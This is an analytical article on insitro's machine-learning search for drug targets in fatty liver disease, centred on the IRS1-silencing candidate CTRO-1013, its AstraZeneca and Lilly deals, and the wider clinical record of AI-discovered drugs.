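The three years ended in 2022, and neither company appears to have announced a drug against any target from the alliance. The targets may have been poor, but Gilead may also have lost interest in MASH. In December 2019, Gilead reported that combinations of its MASH drugs had missed the main goal of a trial called ATLAS.

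insitro has said more about its work with Bristol Myers Squibb on ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The two companies signed a five-year agreement in 2020. In October 2025 insitro (2025) announced that the work had produced a new target, and that the companies would now look for molecules to act on it. AstraZeneca may not have to wait as long in MASH, where insitro already has models and data, but the ALS work shows how slow target discovery can be.

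### The agreements with Eli Lilly

By 2024 insitro was developing its own drugs, and it signed three agreements with Eli Lilly to help. Two gave insitro an option to use Lilly's version of GalNAc, the sugar that carries drugs into liver cells, with two siRNAs against different liver genes. Under the third, the companies would develop an antibody together for another metabolic target. insitro kept worldwide rights to all three programmes and Lilly could earn milestone payments and royalties, whereas in the AstraZeneca deal the roles are reversed.

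insitro and Lilly signed another agreement in September 2025, to build models that predict how drug molecules behave in the body, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Such models help chemists design a molecule once they have a target. They do not help anyone decide which gene to act on.

### How insitro finds candidate genes

To find genes that affect a disease, researchers need DNA from many thousands of people and a measure of how severely each person has the disease. For MASH, that measure normally requires a biopsy, which few people in the general population have had. insitro's Virtual Human platform therefore uses models trained to infer the state of the liver from cheaper data, and insitro then looks for genetic variants associated with the inferred values.

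The company's scientists published a detailed account of this for liver fat in January 2024. Somineni, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Machine learning across multiple imaging and biomarker modalities in the UK Biobank*, used data from a study of about half a million British volunteers. Some of the volunteers had had an MRI scan that measures liver fat accurately. The researchers trained three models to reproduce the MRI result from other data:

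- whole-body X-ray scans of the kind doctors use to measure bone density
- levels of 188 substances in the blood
- 37 routine measurements, such as weight, liver enzymes and blood counts

They then applied each model to volunteers who had no MRI scan. About 2% of these volunteers had a diagnosis of fatty liver disease, but the models predicted liver fat above the diagnostic threshold in 25% to 29%. A search that relied on diagnoses would have missed most people with the disease and counted them as healthy.

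Next came a genome-wide association study, which tests millions of variants one at a time. For each variant, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

predicted liver fat = a + b × (copies of the variant) + adjustments

A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant, and b is the average change in liver fat with each copy. The adjustments account for age, sex, body size and ancestry. Because the study tested about 10.9 million variants, many would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. Geneticists therefore require p < 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers group them into one region, or locus, which may contain several genes.

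An association does not show which gene in the region matters, or whether a drug should raise or lower its activity. insitro tries to answer both questions in human liver cells, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch a gene off or raise its activity. If the cells store less fat with the gene off, insitro tests a drug against that gene in animals.

### How accurate the predictions are

The table shows how the three models performed. R² is the share of the variation in MRI-measured liver fat that a model's predictions explain. Multiplying R² by the number of people gives a rough estimate of how many MRI scans would have been as informative as the model's predictions.

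| Data | People in the genetic analysis | R² | Equivalent MRI scans | Loci found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI itself | 23,658 | | 24,000 | 7 |
| X-ray scans | 46,461 | 0.64 | 30,000 | 15 |
| Blood substances | 82,138 | 0.34 | 28,000 | 55 |
| Routine measurements | 262,927 | 0.37 | 97,000 | 314 |

The routine measurements yielded the most loci because they were available for so many people. In total the models found 321 loci, 312 of them new. One new locus contained the gene for FGF21, the hormone that efruxifermin mimics. Trials had already shown that FGF21 drugs help patients, so the method had found a gene that matters in MASH.

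But the blood-substance model found nearly four times as many loci as the X-ray model, though both used about the same amount of information on liver fat. Many of the extra loci probably affect the blood substances themselves and have little to do with the liver.

The same model also got the direction of effect wrong for two of the best-known genes. It linked the harmful variant of PNPLA3 to less liver fat, and it made the same kind of error with APOE. The PNPLA3 error probably arose because the variant keeps fat in the liver. Carriers therefore tend to have less fat in their blood, and a model that infers liver fat from blood would underestimate their liver fat. A company that relied on this model alone could design a drug that does the opposite of what patients need.

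The researchers checked their new loci against a study of 9,491 people with diagnosed fatty liver disease. Of the 196 new loci from routine measurements that they could compare, 153 (78%) had an effect in the same direction in that study. False associations would agree about half the time by chance. If true associations always agreed, they would make up about 56% of these loci (2 × 78% − 100%). By the same calculation, the share would be about 76% among loci that the X-ray model also supported, where 88% agreed, and 28% among those that neither of the other models supported, where 64% agreed. These estimates may be low, because small true effects can appear to point the wrong way in a study of this size.

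Somineni and colleagues also repeated the prediction after leaving out individual measurements or groups of related ones, and the results barely changed. A single blood test is therefore unlikely to have created the associations. The results could still be biased towards genes that affect insulin resistance, because insulin resistance alters many of the measurements at once.

Zachary McCaw, then at insitro, and colleagues published a partial remedy in *Nature Genetics* in 2024. Their method analyses real measurements and predictions together, so a poor model makes the study less sensitive but does not create false associations. insitro does not appear to have said whether it used this method in its later MASH work.

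The genetic analysis has two further limits that matter for AstraZeneca. It included only people of white British ancestry, although the frequency of variants such as the one in PNPLA3 differs greatly between populations. It also measured fat, but scarring determines how patients fare. insitro now says it infers scarring too, but it does not appear to have published how accurate those inferences are.

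### Why insitro chose IRS1

By November 2025 insitro had combined its data into a single estimate of liver fat for about 263,000 people, and the number of loci had risen to 480. The company describes IRS1 as the strongest of these signals.

When insulin binds to its receptor on a liver cell, the receptor activates insulin receptor substrate 1 (IRS1), which passes the signal on through other proteins. In the liver, the signal mainly switches on the genes for making fat and reduces the release of sugar into the blood. In a person with insulin resistance, the signal still switches on those genes but does less to limit sugar release, so the liver makes too much of both fat and sugar. Weakening the signal might therefore reduce the fat.

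insitro tested this in human liver cells. When its scientists switched off IRS1 with CRISPR, the cells stored less fat, and when they turned the gene up, the cells stored more. The experiments included liver cells from human donors as well as a line that came from a liver tumour. Neither can show what happens to scarring, which depends on stellate cells and immune cells.

insitro's *Revealing MASLD's Genetic Architecture* (2025) reported that people with more damaging IRS1 variants had more liver fat and higher liver enzymes. CTRO-1013 also reduces IRS1, so on that evidence alone it should increase liver fat rather than reduce it.

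The likely explanation is that inherited variants affect the whole body, while the drug affects only the liver. Fat tissue needs IRS1 to store fat properly. In 2011, Tuomas Kilpeläinen and colleagues found that people with a common variant near IRS1 had less body fat but more insulin resistance, and that the variant was associated with lower IRS1 activity in fat tissue. If fat tissue cannot store fat, more fat ends up in the liver. Reducing IRS1 only in the liver could therefore still help.

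This is plausible, but unlike PCSK9, IRS1 has no known natural mutation that mimics the drug, since such a mutation would have to reduce the protein in the liver and leave it normal elsewhere. The case for lowering IRS1 in the liver depends on evidence from cells and animals, the kind that supported selonsertib. IRS1 may therefore not get the full advantage that genetic support usually gives a target.

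IRS1's first place among the 480 signals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a gene so central to insulin would rank high partly by affecting the measurements that the model uses to infer liver fat. In the 2024 study, loci linked to insulin resistance, such as COBLL1 and INSR, gave stronger signals as the researchers moved to the larger and cruder datasets, while PNPLA3, the best-established liver gene, gave a weaker one.

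### What silencing IRS1 did in animals

insitro (2026) presented its main animal results at the American Diabetes Association's meeting in New Orleans on 8 June 2026.

| Animals and treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Obese mice, one month after a single dose | IRS1 in the liver down 85%, fat synthesis down 59%, liver triglycerides down 45% |
| Mice with diet-induced liver scarring, 16 weeks of monthly doses | TIMP-1 down 37%, CK-18 down 68% |
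| Monkeys, 90 days | Lasting reduction in IRS1, no change in blood sugar control |

The percentages for the mice with scarring are relative to untreated mice. In November 2025, insitro had reported a larger, 60% fall in liver triglycerides. insitro did not explain the difference, which could come from the dose, the length of treatment or the animals.

The first row of results fits the proposed mechanism well. The drug reached its target, and the liver made less fat and contained less a month later. But people may benefit less than mice. In the patients Kerry Donnelly and colleagues studied, the liver had made only 26% of the fat it contained. Cutting that source by 59% would reduce the total supply by about 15%. The benefit could be larger, because a liver cell that makes less fat also tends to burn more.

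A trial of another drug, Sagimet Biosciences' denifanstat, provides some evidence that blocking fat synthesis helps patients. Denifanstat blocks an enzyme that assembles fatty acids. Rohit Loomba and colleagues reported in 2024 that, among patients in the phase 2b trial who had a second biopsy, fibrosis improved in 41% of those on denifanstat and 18% of those on placebo. The trial had only 168 patients, but its results make fat synthesis a more credible drug target than IRS1's genetics alone would.

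The evidence on scarring is much weaker. TIMP-1 blocks the enzymes that clear collagen, and CK-18 comes from dying liver cells. A fall in both suggests less injury and perhaps less stimulus to form scars, but neither measures how much scar the liver contains. To measure scar, pathologists need to stain slices of liver and quantify the collagen. In June insitro said it was still analysing tissue, and it does not appear to have published a reduction in collagen.

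insitro argues that the drug acts on scarring partly independently of fat. Part of its evidence is genetic, because the association between IRS1 and fibrosis remained after the company adjusted for liver fat. But adjusting for a rough estimate of liver fat removes only part of fat's influence, and the rest can look like a separate effect on scarring. The mouse results do not settle the matter either, since a liver with 45% less fat would probably suffer less injury anyway. The drug is also designed to act in the liver's main cells, so any effect on stellate cells would probably be indirect.

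Even a clear reduction in scarring in mice would be modest evidence that the drug will work in people. Mice on a fattening diet develop the disease in months, whereas it takes decades in people, and obeticholic acid also had good results in animals. Mouse studies can show that a drug reaches the liver and does roughly what its designers intended, but they are a poor guide to whether a person with F3 fibrosis will improve.

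### The risk to blood sugar

A drug that weakens the insulin signal could raise blood sugar, because the same signal that promotes fat synthesis also suppresses the liver's release of sugar. Many people with MASH already have type 2 diabetes, so this would be a serious side effect.

A second protein, IRS2, can perform some of IRS1's functions, so it should provide some protection. Mice whose livers lack both proteins develop diabetes. But in 2016 Naoto Kubota and colleagues found that removing IRS1 from mouse livers was enough to make them resistant to both of insulin's main effects. They also found that high insulin levels in obese mice reduce IRS2 but leave IRS1 largely unchanged. Obese people, who are the most likely to take the drug, may therefore depend on IRS1 more than lean people do.

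insitro's monkey result is reassuring as far as it goes. Blood sugar control did not change over 90 days, although the company did not report that the monkeys were obese or diabetic. It also announced no blood sugar results for the obese mice, which would have been a harder test. The drug reduces IRS1 without eliminating it, and the remaining 15% or so in mice may be enough to control sugar.

The question is more pressing because siRNAs act for months. Patients like infrequent injections, but they could not quickly clear the drug if their blood sugar rose. Doctors could treat them with existing diabetes drugs. Semaglutide would be the obvious choice, but then the patient would be taking one MASH drug to correct the side effects of another. insitro's first trials will need to include people with insulin resistance early on, because the problem might not appear in healthy volunteers.

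### Human trials and the AstraZeneca deal

Human trials of CTRO-1013 do not appear to have begun. In June 2026 insitro expected the first one to start that year, but by September insitro (2026) described its programmes for liver fat and fibrosis as "entering the clinic in early 2027". A delay of a few months is common at this stage, when companies complete safety studies in animals and manufacture the drug. A first trial would test safety and perhaps liver fat, so biopsy results are unlikely before about 2029.

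Neither company has disclosed whether CTRO-1013 is part of the AstraZeneca deal, but it is probably separate. According to Wingrove, insitro's work under the deal ends at the development-candidate stage, which CTRO-1013 has already passed. The pharmaphorum report describes a search for new targets and does not mention the drug. Lilly may also have a financial claim on CTRO-1013 if it is one of the two siRNAs covered by the 2024 agreements.

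If the drug is separate from the deal, AstraZeneca is paying for the data and methods that led to IRS1 and will have to choose among other genes. insitro's remaining 479 liver-fat signals are an obvious place to start, although many may be false or have little effect on scarring. The two companies could also become competitors, since insitro would be developing its own MASH drug while helping AstraZeneca find another.

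### What insitro has published on the heart

insitro does not appear to have published a target or a drug candidate for any cardiomyopathy. Its closest public work is on brown fat, which burns energy to produce heat. BioPharma Boardroom's *insitro Uncovers Novel Peripheral Obesity Target Through AI-Enabled Brown Fat Genetics* describes a similar search that led to a target called BAT-01. Silencing it in the fat of obese mice reduced their weight by 15%. The researchers linked a genetic tendency towards more brown fat to several cardiometabolic traits, but that is a long way from a disease of heart muscle.

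The company gained some relevant experience when Hideo Makimura joined as chief medical officer in September 2026, a month before the AstraZeneca deal. At Affinia Therapeutics, he had overseen a gene therapy for dilated cardiomyopathy caused by BAG3 mutations, and the FDA has cleared that therapy for human trials. Before that, at Johnson & Johnson, he led the phase 1 work on the PNPLA3 silencer that Madrigal later licensed. But Makimura's job is to run clinical trials, and AstraZeneca will run the trials for drugs from this deal itself.

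insitro's method could transfer to the heart because many of the British volunteers also had heart scans. A model could measure the size and pumping strength of each heart, and a genetic study could then look for variants that affect them. Other researchers have already done this. In 2020 James Pirruccello and colleagues analysed heart scans from about 36,000 of the volunteers and found 45 new loci, and people whose variants favoured a larger chamber were more likely to develop dilated cardiomyopathy. insitro would need to find something that this public work has missed.

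Heart muscle disease is also harder to study in volunteers than fatty liver, partly because it is rarer. About 2,000 of the half a million volunteers would have dilated cardiomyopathy at a rate of 1 in 250, whereas more than 100,000 have fatty livers. Studying healthy hearts can help, but a gene that slightly changes the size of a normal heart may not control what happens in a failing one. In 2021 Rafik Tadros and colleagues found that common variants often had opposite effects on hypertrophic and dilated cardiomyopathy, so a drug that helped patients with one disease could harm patients with the other.

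Laboratory models of the heart are weaker too. Scientists can turn stem cells into beating heart cells, but these resemble fetal cells more than adult ones. A company that finds a promising gene must also get a drug to the heart. GalNAc delivers gene silencers to the liver, but no approved drug uses an equivalent for the heart. Koller therefore seems right to expect the heart work to take longer.

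### AstraZeneca's earlier alliance with BenevolentAI

AstraZeneca had an earlier AI deal with BenevolentAI, a London company. In April 2019 the two began working on chronic kidney disease and idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In January 2022 they extended the work for three years and added heart failure and lupus. AstraZeneca paid $15 million upfront for the extension.

BenevolentAI assembled published papers, patents, genetic data and experimental results into a large network of connections between genes, drugs and diseases. Its models then ranked genes by how likely they were to matter in a disease, and scientists from BenevolentAI and AstraZeneca chose which to test. insitro relies more on measurements from people and on its own experiments. That should make its findings harder for a rival to reproduce, which would address Sharon Barr's main concern about targets that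 everyone can read about.

AstraZeneca chose the alliance's first target, for kidney disease, in January 2021 and had five by late 2022. In 2024 it added targets for heart failure and lupus. But nearly six years after choosing the first target, AstraZeneca does not appear to have named any of them or announced a human trial of a drug based on one. This does not prove that the projects failed, since some may be continuing in the laboratory and AstraZeneca does not always disclose what its early drugs act on.

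BenevolentAI's eczema drug, BEN-2293, failed to reduce itching or inflammation in a phase 2a trial in 2023. The company cut about half its staff that year and delisted in 2025, three years after going public at a valuation of about €1.5 billion. The eczema drug's failure is not direct evidence about the heart failure target, but a partner in that condition can contribute little to later research.

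The alliance is a warning for the insitro deal that a selected target can bring a milestone payment and a press release years before anyone knows whether a drug against it helps patients. AstraZeneca has reduced one part of this risk by making insitro responsible for producing a development candidate, not just a list of genes.

### The record of AI-discovered drugs

智通财经 counted about 175 AI-originated programmes in human trials since 2019 and no approved drug as of October 2026. Drugs typically take around ten years to get from their first human trial to approval, so even the programmes that started in 2019 would not normally be finished yet. If 10% of the 175 succeed, which is about the usual rate, 17 or 18 drugs will eventually be approved. The lack of approvals so far is evidence against the boldest promises of faster development, but it is little evidence of whether AI drugs fail more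 or less often than others.

Results from individual phases are more informative. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in clinical trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, against an industry average of roughly half. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, against an average of just under 30%. Because the phase 2 sample was only ten drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI may have made no difference at that stage.

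Phase 2 is the most important stage for insitro. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves as expected in the body, and better molecular design software should help with that. A bad target is usually discovered only in phase 2, when patients take the drug and do not improve. AI can therefore produce many well-made molecules that pass phase 1 without improving the choice of targets.

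The developers of Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib used computer models extensively to design it, and it succeeded in phase 3 trials in late 2025. But it blocks TYK2, an enzyme that an approved psoriasis drug already blocked. Zasocitinib shows that computers can help make a better molecule for a known target, which is not what AstraZeneca has asked insitro to do.

Few drugs against AI-chosen targets have reached patients, and their results are mixed. The most encouraging is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, which blocks an enzyme called TNIK in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In a phase 2a trial of 71 people, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily show a smaller benefit, but the result is an early sign that blocking an AI-chosen target can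 help treat a scarring disease.

Verge Genomics used machine learning on tissue from ALS patients to choose the enzyme PIKfyve as a drug target, an approach close to insitro's in its reliance on human data. Verge dropped its drug in December 2024 after it showed no benefit in a small trial. AstraZeneca's rare-disease division had hired Verge to look for targets in 2023.

These drugs may not reflect what current AI methods can do, because companies chose most of the targets now in phase 2 before 2022, and models and datasets have improved a great deal since. But better models cannot shorten a 52-week biopsy trial or supply data on human scarring that nobody has collected. insitro has raised more than $750 million since 2018 and has nine drug programmes, none of which had reached a human trial as of September 2026.
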